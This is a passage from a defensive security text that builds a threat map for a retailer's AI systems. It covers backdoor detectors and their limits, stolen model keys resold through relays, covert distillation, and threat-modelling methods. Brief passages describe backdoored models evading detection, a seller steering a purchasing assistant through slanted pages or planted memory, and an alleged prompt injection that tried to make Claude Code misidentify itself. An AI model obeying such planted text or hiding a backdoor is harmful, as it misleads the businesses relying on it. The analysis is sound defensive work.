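The last row covers every detector submitted, and the other rows show the best scores for trigger inversion. The perfect score in April 2024 came from a test with only 12 models. Reese and colleagues then tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 other models, whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The scores varied, and the worst were close to guessing. An attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly may accept an unreliable backdoor. The earlier question-answering detectors coped better with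 weak backdoors, and their scores typically fell by less than 0.05. TrojAI did not test models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Clean models can also set off a backdoor detector, because they can learn accidental shortcuts that resemble backdoors, such as associating cows with grass. Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, about 99% of its alarms will be false.

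Removing a backdoor is also difficult. One team's method for image classifiers reduced the attack's success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean pictures at 96%. But Reese and colleagues warn that nobody can be certain a repaired model is free of backdoors.

### What a buyer can check

The publisher's name is the easiest thing to check, and likes, downloads and a place on the trending list are no substitute for checking it. OpenAI published the real Privacy Filter under "openai", and a buyer who followed a link from OpenAI's own website would not have reached the imitation. Chang and colleagues recommend tracking where components come from, scanning models and analysing dependencies. The first of these would have been enough to catch the fake filter.

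The buyer should then look at the files. It is safer to choose weights in a number-only format, such as safetensors, and to switch off the option that lets the loading software run code from the repository. If a model needs its own code, somebody has to read it. A request to install a helper, open a password-protected archive or paste a command is a good reason to stop.

Testing a downloaded model on a spare computer with no stored passwords and no internet connection limits the damage it can do. The fake filter's loader could not have fetched its command on such a computer. But a test without incident does not prove that a model is safe, because the stealer also looked for signs of a test environment and might have stayed inactive.

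Pinning a version protected many LiteLLM users, but it helps less here because the fake filter and money-radar both fetched outside material when they ran. The attacker could therefore change what they did without releasing a new version. Unit 42 recommends reading a skill's files line by line and comparing its network connections with its documentation.

A buyer has much less chance of finding a backdoor in the weights. For a small fraud detector, the retailer could hire a specialist to train comparison models and analyse the differences, though this may cost more than training its own. No detector is reliable enough to rule out a backdoor in a large language model. The retailer can prefer a developer that documents its training and would lose customers if a backdoor were found. Reese and colleagues also recommend testing by a dedicated team before deployment, and filtering and monitoring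 afterwards.

If somebody has run a malicious loader on Windows, HiddenLayer advises wiping the computer rather than trying to clean it. From a different machine, the owner should replace every stored password and key and end all open sessions. A stolen session cookie can let a thief into an account without the password or a second proof of identity.

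## Stealing model access, data and model behaviour

Most of the attackers described so far want an AI system to misbehave, but a thief usually wants it to keep working, because nobody will pay to use a broken model. The retailer's customer-service agent may answer every customer correctly while a stranger uses the same key and the retailer pays for it.

Thieves steal access to a model by copying a key, and steal code and data by copying files. They can also imitate much of a model's behaviour by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, without breaking into anything. The value of each theft depends on who will buy or use the result.

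### How stolen access reaches its buyers

AI companies usually bill by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. According to Unit 42's *Token Jacking* (August 2026), many set no limit on token use, because a limit could interrupt a customer's work, and they bill at the end of each cycle. Someone who steals a customer's API key, for example with a malicious package or a password stealer, can therefore use the model heavily before the customer sees an invoice. Unit 42 calls this token jacking, and other researchers call it LLMjacking.

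Many thieves resell the access through intermediaries called transfer stations. The operator loads a pool of keys into relay software, often one of a few free packages. Customers buy credits, often anonymously through Chinese marketplaces such as Taobao, and send their requests to the relay. The relay picks a working key, forwards the request to the AI company, returns the answer and deducts credits. The customer never sees the key, and when an owner cancels one, the relay can switch to another. Many customers are developers who want a lower price or models they can't buy in their own country. Some operators pass requests to a weaker model than the customer paid for, or search the conversations for data worth stealing.

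Unit 42 has handled cases in which attackers connected accidentally exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. The report gives neither the number of cases nor the typical loss, and it advertises Palo Alto Networks' own products against this kind of theft. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, changed the figure to "millions of dollars".

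Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) gives similar numbers, drawn from incidents that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated. According to the summary in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), some victims' charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and the largest bills reached $1 million. One thief made over 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. That is about $2 a request, which suggests long, expensive jobs such as programming.

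Okta, which sells login software, lists three more losses: nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 at another and $25,000 for a software architect. Some of the million-dollar cases in these reports may be the same incident, so they show that such bills are possible, not that they are common. Bills seem to have grown. The security company Sysdig put the possible cost at over $46,000 a day when it first described the practice in May 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024).

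### What stolen access is worth

Thieves earn less than their victims are billed, because stolen access sells at a discount. Jet Night, which the thief with 500,000 requests was supplying, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100–250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that another marketplace, silver.inc, sold access to more than 30 providers at 40–60% off. In a Financial Times interview summarised by Wallstreetcn, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, mentioned discounts of up to 97%. At these rates, a million dollars' worth of stolen use would bring in between $30,000 and $600,000.

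Jet Night's low price does not necessarily mean that it uses stolen keys, although Google believes it could not make a profit at that price without them. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) describes resellers who use free trial credits, or who sign up with stolen cards and never pay. Some also route their customers' requests through badly built support chatbots, so the retailer's own agent could end up writing code for strangers.

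A low price is even weaker evidence for models that anyone can download. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that one reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, a Chinese model, compared with the official price of $1.12. The reseller might be running GLM on its own computers, or supplying a smaller model under the same name.

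Demand for AI accounts on criminal forums is growing. Their average price on the forums that Google watches more than doubled during 2026, although more people were selling them, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. Some sellers promise a replacement if the AI company blocks an account.

Some buyers want stolen access to launch further attacks. One forum seller offers a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI. The buyer pastes in stolen keys, then chooses targets and a budget. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 computers, a figure the security company Bitsight could not verify. But using stolen keys would make attacks even cheaper than low-cost agents already have, because the keys' owners pay for every attempt.

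### Why high limits attract thieves

The income from one stolen key is roughly:

r × min(L, u × t)

Here u is the value, at official prices, of the usage the thief can sell per hour, and t is the number of hours until the key stops working. L is the key's spending limit, and r is the share of the official price that buyers pay. The owner's bill is the same expression without r.

Suppose a thief uses a stolen key to resell model access worth $100,000 an hour at the official price, charging buyers a tenth of that price, and the owner cancels the key after five hours. In this hypothetical case, the thief earns $50,000 and the owner owes $500,000. If the key had a $2,000 spending limit, the thief would earn $200 and the owner would owe $2,000. The owner's normal spending doesn't affect these amounts, so a small company with an unlimited key is as attractive a target as a large one.

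Companies often set high limits to encourage experiments. Raj Shastrakar, who heads Unit 42 in India, told Business Standard that developers' accounts can also carry permission to create new keys and switch on new models. A thief who gets into such an account can raise the limit as well as use it up. In several of Mandiant's cases, the attackers turned on AI services that had been off when they broke in.

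A thief also has to decide how quickly to use a key. Heavy use brings in money sooner but is easier to notice. Some thieves first test keys with requests too small to set off an alert. The thief who made 500,000 requests in a working day evidently wanted to finish before the owner noticed.

### Training a model on another model's answers

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes this project and others. Distillation doesn't copy the stronger model's weights or reproduce all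 its abilities, and it still takes computing power, but the developer can train many times on a difficult answer it paid for once.

Much distillation is lawful and ordinary. Companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and Google sells tools for doing so.

A developer may instead breach a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission to do so. A company that breaks these terms from an account in its own name risks losing the account or being sued. American companies do this too. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

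In covert extraction, the developer also spreads requests over many accounts, hides where they come from or uses a transfer station, so that the AI company can't enforce its terms. If the station runs on stolen keys, a third party pays for the training data. Google calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual-property theft, but Reuters reports that distillation itself is not illegal. Someone with only the finished model may be unable to tell which of these methods produced it.

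The distiller saves time and research costs, and wants the stronger model to stay as good as possible. The distiller usually enters through the business layer by posing as a customer, and steals the model's answers, which belong to the data layer.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of covert extraction. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies have taken billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to the scale, the breach of terms and the concealment, which included transfer stations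 and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. MiniMax allegedly used prompt injection to try to convince Anthropic's Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

The advisory says that DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release early that year. Either some dates or names are wrong, or the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

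The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $100,000, which would add little to the total. The criticism makes more sense if, by the true cost, the agencies mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce such data without American models.

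Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The six companies did not immediately comment. US officials had raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting on intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

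The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. The same official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and had an interest in defending their side. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which are good evidence that the practice is widespread but do not measure its effect. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, and the companies that could do this have little reason to publish the result.

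### What stolen code sells for

After the Shai-Hulud worm hit Mistral AI in May 2026, TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 of the company's internal code repositories, some five gigabytes, for $25,000. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the price was negotiable and the group would sell to only one buyer, which could be Mistral. If nobody paid within a week, the group would publish everything. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* notes that the post included no samples or proof. The file names suggested code for training and running models, and one mentioned a 2025 request for proposals from Pfizer.

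Mistral confirmed that intruders had briefly accessed a code management system, but told reporters that they had not reached its core repositories, hosted services, users' data or research environments. Its technical advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), mentions one affected developer's device but no stolen repositories. The theft was probably real, though, because according to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*, the company's spokesperson said the attackers had sent an extract containing code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing. "Non-core" is Mistral's own description, and such code can still help someone find a way in.

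| What the seller offered | Asking price | Price elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A month of unlimited model access (Jet Night) | About $60 | $100–250 |
| Access to over 30 providers (silver.inc) | 40–60% below the official price | The official price |
| About 450 Mistral repositories | $25,000 | No legal market |
| 3,800 GitHub repositories | $95,000 | No legal market |

The last row comes from another TeamPCP offer that month, which Hackread reported. The asking price works out to $25 a repository, compared with about $56 for Mistral's. Nobody has confirmed that either sale went through.

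On these figures, a single key without a spending limit could earn a thief more than all of Mistral's stolen code. Thousands of developers will pay for cheap access, but few people can use a rival's code. A legitimate company that bought the code would risk a lawsuit, and code for training models soon goes out of date. The buyer also has to trust the thief not to sell the files again. In September someone advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Mistral denied any new intrusion, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) describes the files as looking much like those from May.

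The asking price is a poor guide to Mistral's possible loss. If ten engineers spent two weeks searching the repositories for passwords and weaknesses at $100 an hour, the work would cost $80,000, over three times the asking price, not counting any losses from customers leaving or rivals learning something. Paying TeamPCP would not have avoided this work, because Mistral could not have known whether the group had kept a copy. OpenAI lost credentials and a limited amount of source code in the same campaign, according to Хакер, a Russian computer magazine. It had to replace the certificates that sign its software, and old versions of its Mac application were due to stop working.

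Attackers who can't find a buyer for stolen files can extort the owner, who values them most. SiliconANGLE reports that one group stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both unless it was paid. The attacker's gain then depends more on the damage the victim fears than on the resale price.

The risk of arrest can also change whether a theft is worthwhile. *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (Mon Guide Finance, 2026) reports that in August, Australian police arrested two men aged 21 and 23 and charged them as alleged core members of TeamPCP. For a thief who would give up $500,000 to avoid prison, a 5% chance of conviction would cancel out a $25,000 sale. But police say the group compromised over a thousand organisations, so the thieves could spread that risk over many sales.

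### Lowering the resale value

An owner who cannot prevent every theft can still make what is stolen worth less. The table applies four defences, each used alone, to the hypothetical key above, which earned the thief $50,000.

| Defence | Owner's bill | Thief's income |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| The key expires after an hour | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| An alert leads staff to cancel the key after 15 minutes | $25,000 | $2,500 |
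| The key has a $2,000 spending cap | $2,000 | $200 |
| The key works only from the owner's network | $0 | $0 |

Spending caps are the simplest of these. If stealing a key costs a thief $300, a low enough cap alone makes the theft unprofitable. It may not deter someone who collects keys with a worm, because each additional key costs almost nothing. The cap has to block requests rather than only send an alert, which nobody may see. The thief also must not be able to raise it. In one case ITmedia describes, an intruder with a stolen token asked the cloud provider for a higher quota of graphics chips.

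A daily spending cap can interrupt service for honest users. If the retailer normally spends $300 a day on its agent, a cap of $500 might cut off customers during a sale. A cap of $1,500 leaves more room but lets a thief take more. A vandal might also reach the cap on purpose to shut the agent down. Separate keys for the agent and the purchasing assistant would at least keep one running.

Short-lived keys don't stop a thief who acts within minutes or is still inside the owner's systems. Binding a key to a network or a particular machine is stronger, because a relay elsewhere cannot use it. But in the ITmedia case, the attacker set up relay software inside the victim's cloud account and opened it to the internet, so the requests came from an approved location. These controls also lock out honest developers when they travel or change servers, and a fault in the system that issues keys can stop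 every program that needs one.

Usage monitoring works best when normal use is steady. Hultquist warns that a company new to AI may mistake a thief's traffic for growth in its own use. The retailer could still watch for events that should be rare, such as someone creating a new key or switching on a model for the first time. To investigate an alert, staff may want to read stored requests, which can contain customers' private messages.

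AI companies can also monitor for distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the agencies' advisory, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum. An honest company that runs agents overnight would look much the same. Distillers are probably a tiny share of customers, so most alarms could be false, as with backdoor detectors. Stronger identity checks would reduce false alarms but mean more paperwork and less privacy.

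Output limits make each answer less valuable to a thief. The retailer can restrict its customer-service agent to short replies about orders so that nobody can resell it as a programming assistant, though customers with complicated problems may find it less helpful. For AI companies, the agencies suggest showing less of a model's reasoning, varying its style, or sending suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. Not telling them makes it harder for distillers to adapt, but a wrongly suspected customer would pay full price for worse answers and not know to complain. If that customer were the retailer, and its fraud checks or refund decisions depended on those answers, its own customers would be harmed too.

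## Drawing the threat map

The people with a reason to attack the retailer include customers who lie about kettles, a kettle seller, a fraud ring and thieves who want its model keys. A threat map puts them in one table, so the retailer can compare them and see where their attack routes cross. Nobody has published a standard way to draw one, so the procedure below borrows from five older methods of threat modelling. Combining methods is common. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018) surveyed the field for the US Department of Homeland Security and found no single framework sufficient for the department's programme on protecting financial companies.

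### What the older methods cover

| Method | Question the analyst answers | Does the analyst consider gain? |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | What kinds of violation could affect each part of the system? | No |
| Attack trees | By which routes could someone reach a goal, and what would each cost? | Partly: the tree starts from a goal but puts no value on it |
| PASTA | Which attacks would damage the aims of the business? | Partly: the defender's loss comes first |
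| Intel's risk assessment | Which attackers pose more risk than we accept, and what do they want? | Yes, but in words and not amounts |
| MITRE ATLAS | Which techniques have people used or tested against AI? | Hardly |

Microsoft developed STRIDE in 1999 for its own programmers. The name covers six categories of threat, which are spoofing (claiming a false identity), tampering, repudiation (doing something and then denying it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts diagram how data moves through the system and check each part for all six. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE for beginners, who might otherwise forget a whole category, but warns that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker.

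The retailer would soon notice gaps in STRIDE. A customer who falsely denies receiving a kettle roughly fits the repudiation category, but one who falsely claims that the kettle arrived broken fits none of the categories. Neither does a seller who publishes a flattering list on its own website. The security company Sophos used STRIDE to sort attacks on AI infrastructure, interfaces and models, and put prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering. An engineer can use such a table to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't show who would profit from them.

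The Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis (PASTA) dates from a 2015 book by Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana. In its seven stages, analysts define the business objectives, set the technical scope, break down the application, study the threats, look for vulnerabilities, model attacks and weigh the risk. According to *Understanding PASTA Threat Modeling*, from UcedaVélez's company VerSprite, a finding counts as high risk only if analysts can trace it to a business objective and a plausible attacker.

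This is a good rule because it would keep the retailer from worrying about a flaw that nobody could exploit. But PASTA starts from the defender's loss rather than the attacker's gain. A kettle seller who steers the purchasing assistant may gain a lot while costing the retailer little, so PASTA would rank the attack low without showing how often to expect it. *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a chapter of a course text, adds that the method relies on threats others have already met and can miss those that arise from a system's unusual design.

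Intel's method comes closest to a threat map. Intel's *Prioritizing Information Security Risks with Threat Agent Risk Assessment* (2010) describes its purpose as reducing an immense number of possible attacks to the few most likely ones. CIO Wiki's *Threat Agent Risk Assessment (TARA)* sets out the six steps:

1. Rank the current threat from each type of attacker in Intel's library.
2. Pick out the types that exceed the level of risk the company accepts.
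3. Work out what those attackers want, from their motivations and capabilities.
4. Identify the methods they would probably use.
5. Find where those methods meet weaknesses that no control covers, and rank these by severity.
6. Direct the security strategy at the worst of them.

The attacker's aim therefore comes before the weakness. The UK Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling* also tells teams to gather information on attackers' motivation, intent and capability first. Intel's analysts describe the aim only in words, whereas the profit formula calculates whether the attack would pay.

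ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, provides evidence about methods. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique now has a maturity level. The lowest, "Feasible", means the technique has worked in research, while "Demonstrated" and "Realized" indicate stronger evidence. In the July 2026 release, MITRE labels the poisoning of an assistant's memory Demonstrated, although Microsoft had found companies attempting it by February. The label is defensible because Microsoft counted only attempts, but an attack can be common before MITRE labels it Realized.

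MITRE's newer catalogue, F3, covers how attackers get paid. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) presents it as an extension of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary break-ins. F3 adds two stages: "positioning", in which a fraudster who has got in prepares accounts or data, and "monetization", in which the fraudster turns stolen assets into usable money. In the Instagram thefts, linking an account to a new email address would be positioning, and selling the account name would be monetization. The threat map has a separate payoff column because the fraud analysts and security staff who built F3 evidently found that a record of the break-in alone was not enough.

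### A small attack tree

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised a way to compare routes of attack. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then breaks each into smaller steps. If any one branch is enough, the attacker's cost is that of the cheapest. If the attacker must complete every branch, the costs add up.

The tree below, with invented costs, shows how a thief could get the retailer's model keys. Any one of the three routes is enough, but the second requires two steps.

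| Route | What the thief pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe an employee who can read the keys | The bribe | $20,000 |
| Infect a developer's computer | A rented password stealer ($1,000) and a convincing message that gets the developer to run it ($500) | $1,500 |
| Take over the gateway package | Skilled work | $100,000 |

Reaching the goal costs the thief $1,500, the price of the cheapest route. If the retailer stopped keeping keys on developers' computers, the thief would turn to bribery, and the cost would rise to $20,000. Schneier makes the same point with a safe. If the owner pays more to the person who knows the combination, the price of a bribe rises from $20,000 to $80,000. The thief's cost rises only to $60,000, because the thief can threaten that person instead.

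The cheapest route changes if the thief does not care whose keys they steal. Spread over the 1,200 victims in the earlier example, the gateway's $100,000 cost comes to about $83 each, which makes it the cheapest of the three routes, although it looked like the most expensive. The retailer therefore needs to draw a separate tree for each kind of attacker. Schneier also recommends this, but for different reasons. Organised criminals may accept the risk of prison, for example, while bored graduate students will rarely try bribery.

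Adding up costs also leaves out the chance of failure. Suppose the bribe works four times in five and the message to the developer one time in twenty, and a thief who fails has to pay the full price again. The average cost of a success is then $25,000 for the bribe and $30,000 for the message, so the bribe is now cheaper. In Schneier's method, analysts can also attach probabilities, legal risk and the need for special equipment to each branch. A small company will seldom have good figures for all of these, but a rough cost and a rough chance of success are probably enough.

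### The procedure

1. **List what the AI system can do and what it holds.** Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to start with what they want to protect, and to look at the system as it runs and not as the design documents describe it. The retailer's system can pay refunds, recommend suppliers, accept or reject orders, and use hosted models at the retailer's expense. It holds customers' messages, order records, fraud labels and keys. The list should also include what each supplier holds for the retailer.

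2. **Ask who would gain from each item.** This reverses Intel's order. A small company knows its own system better than it knows criminals, and "recommends suppliers" leads straight to suppliers, whom the staff might not have thought of as attackers. Intel's types of attacker and their motivations are still useful prompts once the list exists.

3. **Record the entry layer and the payoff layer.** If replacing a supplier would stop the attack, it enters through the supply chain. An attack with two likely entries deserves two rows, because different people would have to deal with them.

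4. **Trace the cheapest route.** An attack tree helps here, and it should include routes that leave the model alone. Schneier's tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email, had many branches that were easier than breaking the encryption, such as recording the screen while the owner read the message. Likewise, a fraudster may find it easier to take over a customer's account than to outwit the refund agent.

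5. **Note what the attacker must spend and find out.** Attackers pay for information as well as tools. If the retailer knows which facts a fraudster needs, it can look for people trying to discover them, and check whether its own website gives them away.

6. **Review the map after each change.** Connecting a new tool, raising a refund limit or hiring a new supplier can each create a gain that was not there before. Some changes happen outside the company. MITRE describes attackers who register the name of a publisher that has been deleted or renamed on a public model hub. A program that still asks for the old name, without specifying a fixed version, may then download the attacker's files. The retailer would have changed nothing, so it also needs a fixed date for reviews.

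### The retailer's map

| Actor | Gain | Entry layer | Payoff layer | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customers and refund fraudsters | Money back for goods that arrived intact | Business | Business | Place an order, tell the agent a false story, receive the refund |
| A kettle seller | Orders that would have gone to a competitor | Data | Business | Publish slanted pages, or plant a line in the assistant's memory; the assistant recommends the seller |
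| A fraud ring with a helper at the labelling company | Goods bought with stolen cards | Supply chain | Business | Bribe an employee to label fraudulent orders as honest, wait for the detector to retrain, place similar orders |
| Criminals who compromise the gateway package | Keys, customers' messages or refunds | Supply chain | Any layer, most often supply chain | Steal the token for publishing the package, upload a malicious release, collect what it copies from each user |
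| Resellers of stolen model keys | Income from cheap model access | Supply chain | Supply chain | Buy or copy a key, connect it to a relay, sell access while the retailer pays the bill |

Several cells were judgement calls. The fraud ring enters through the supply chain only because it bribes someone there, so a ring that only disguised its orders would need a separate row. The resellers are harder to place. They enter through the supply chain if the key came from the gateway, but a developer at the retailer might have published it by mistake. No layer fits that case well, since the fault is the retailer's own. It seems best to keep the resellers under the supply chain, because the key belongs to an outside service, and to note the developer's possible mistake under the route.

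The fifth step of the procedure fills in two more columns:

| Attacker | Must spend on | Must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Refund fraudsters | A script and a supply of customer accounts | Which stories the agent accepts, and for what amounts |
| Kettle seller | Articles, or a button that writes to memory | What the assistant searches for and which sites it reads |
| Fraud ring | A bribe | Who labels the data and roughly when the detector retrains |
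| Package criminals | Skilled work on the package's publishing process | How that process works, but nothing about the retailer |
| Key resellers | Keys and relay software | Whether each key works and which models it opens |

These entries suggest which attacks the retailer could notice early. Refund fraudsters learn what works by trying requests on the agent, so its records should show similar stories with different amounts. Resellers have to test a key before they can sell access with it, and MITRE describes thieves who use tools to check stolen credentials and list the models those credentials give access to. The kettle seller can experiment at home on a copy of the same assistant, where the retailer would see nothing. The package criminals may never have heard of the retailer, and it cannot expect any warning from them.

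### What a list of vulnerabilities leaves out

A consultant might list five vulnerabilities at the retailer: the refund agent relies on what customers say, the purchasing assistant reads pages written by strangers, nobody checks the labels, the gateway updates automatically, and the model keys have no spending limit. The list would be accurate, and someone could work through it in order of technical severity, but it would include the gateway only once.

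At least three groups on the map could gain from attacking the gateway. Package criminals want to break into it, key resellers want the keys it holds, and refund fraudsters could use it to rewrite the model's replies. Criminals who don't want to resell model access themselves can sell the keys to someone who does, so their gain depends on everything that buyers would pay for. The incentive to attack the gateway is therefore larger than any single row of the map suggests.

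MITRE's analysts reached a similar result. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that they mapped several incidents involving the agent OpenClaw to ATLAS and found chokepoints, which are techniques the attackers relied on. The retailer's chokepoint is a component rather than a technique, but both kinds become visible only when someone compares several attacks.

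The labels also affect refunds, because the fraud detector influences decisions on both orders and refunds. If a fraud ring corrupts the labels so that its own orders look honest, the detector may also become more lenient towards similar accounts, some of which may belong to refund fraudsters. The size of this effect would depend on which orders the ring chose. A consultant who recorded "nobody checks the labels" as a data problem would have had no reason to warn whoever runs the refund agent.

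Another difference is that the kettle seller doesn't exploit anything an engineer would call a flaw, because the assistant is supposed to read the web and form a preference. The seller has a row in the threat map only because somebody asked who would gain from that preference.

Three of the five attacks benefit the attacker in the business layer, but only one starts there. Staff who set the refund and purchasing rules therefore have reason to care about attacks that start in outside software or data. The number of rows doesn't measure how often each attack happens, so three rows beginning in the supply chain are not enough to conclude that it is the retailer's greatest danger.

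### Attackers nobody thought of

One objection to threat maps is that they contain only the attackers their makers could imagine. *AI Threats*, a chapter of a book on AI security, describes a mining company that lost money in 2024 after its chief executive travelled abroad. Criminals had set up a fake hotel, with a lobby, one floor of guest rooms and working room service, and used its Wi-Fi to break into guests' computers. Almost a year later, they used the chief executive's email account to tell the finance chief to wire them millions of dollars. The operation probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

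Nobody at the company would have written "criminals build a hotel" in a threat map, but someone who started with what the company could do would have listed payments and asked who might give a false order to pay. The last step of the route, a message from the chief executive's account, is easy to foresee, even though the first is not. This is the main argument for listing items before listing attackers. The method does not help with items nobody listed, such as a tool that an employee connected to the agent without telling anyone.

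Different people also think of different attackers. Microsoft suggests bringing together engineers, product owners, security analysts and people who are good at testing software to its limits. At the retailer, the staff who answer complaints by hand probably know more about false refund claims than any engineer. Schneier suggests giving the finished attack tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary.

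The retailer can also check the map against ATLAS for techniques that would work against it but don't appear in any row. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that sorts techniques by maturity, which would shorten the job. The retailer should include Demonstrated techniques as well as Realized ones, because a search of only the Realized ones would have missed memory poisoning.

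Two people who agree on the facts may still draw different maps. VerSprite concedes that ten analysts who apply PASTA to a hundred systems will end up with ten somewhat different ideas of high, medium and low impact. Numeric scores do not remove these differences by themselves. Microsoft once rated threats with DREAD, a scheme in which analysts scored damage, reliability, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 1 to 10 and took the average. Bodeau and colleagues report that Microsoft came to consider it overly subjective and had stopped using it by 2010. It is more useful to write the reason beside each entry, so that a colleague can disagree with the reason.

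### Suppliers out of sight

Like Mercor's customers, the retailer cannot see which software its supplier runs, so its map cannot show it. If the labelling company uses the same gateway package as the retailer, one malicious release could reach the retailer through both its own computers and the labels, even though the map lists these in two rows that look independent.

An inventory helps map the retailer's own side. In the worked example in *AI Threats*, third-party libraries feed both the training environment and the one that serves customers. A map that showed only the customer-serving environment would miss half of the ways in.

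For everyone else's side of the map, Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) proposes "Know Your Supplier", modelled partly on banks' checks on new customers. A company would look into who owns a supplier, whether outsiders could put pressure on it, and how well it protects data. The proposal covers seven kinds of data component, from training data to the interfaces programs use to call a model, because people tend to worry about one kind at a time and neglect the rest. It also acknowledges that a company can check its suppliers only "to extent possible". A large bank may get answers, but the labelling company could decline to tell a kettle shop which packages it uses.

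The retailer can make up for some of this by working backwards. It may never know how an intruder would get into the labelling company, but it knows the company holds a set of transactions and supplies a set of labels. An intruder could steal the transactions or falsify the labels, whichever unseen package let them in. The retailer can therefore write "unknown" under the route and still fill in the gain and the payoff layer. This works less well for the gateway, which can reach almost everything.

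### Maps that go out of date

A threat map also goes out of date because attacks get cheaper. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists October's additions to ATT&CK, which include techniques that use AI and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Anthropic matched the activity of accounts that had misused its models, observed up to March 2026, to ATT&CK and counted 13,873 actions across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Earlier research on agents concentrated on finding and exploiting flaws, and these figures suggest that attackers also use AI in the later stages of an attack. The figures do not show how much money AI saved the attackers or how many attacks succeeded.

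The catalogues are changing quickly as well. In September 2025 ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. A single phase of MITRE's project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which ended in April 2026, added more than 45 new ones, and MITRE now publishes updates every month. A retailer that checks its map against ATLAS once a year will be using an outdated version most of the time. But few small companies could manage a monthly review, and most of the new techniques will not be relevant to them.

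A quicker solution is to record the cost at which each attack would become worthwhile. For the forged supplier documents described earlier, that is $4,000. If the row contains this figure and a date, the reviewer only has to ask whether someone could now carry out the attack for less. The reviewer may get the answer wrong, since attackers do not publish their costs, but the check takes minutes and does not require redrawing the map.

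### A row for the worst case

A map that ranks attackers by incentive will put rare, severe attacks near the bottom or leave them out. Microsoft objects to ranking risks by multiplying impact and likelihood, because a small likelihood makes a terrible outcome look acceptable. It proposes ranking risks by impact and using likelihood only to choose the kind of response.

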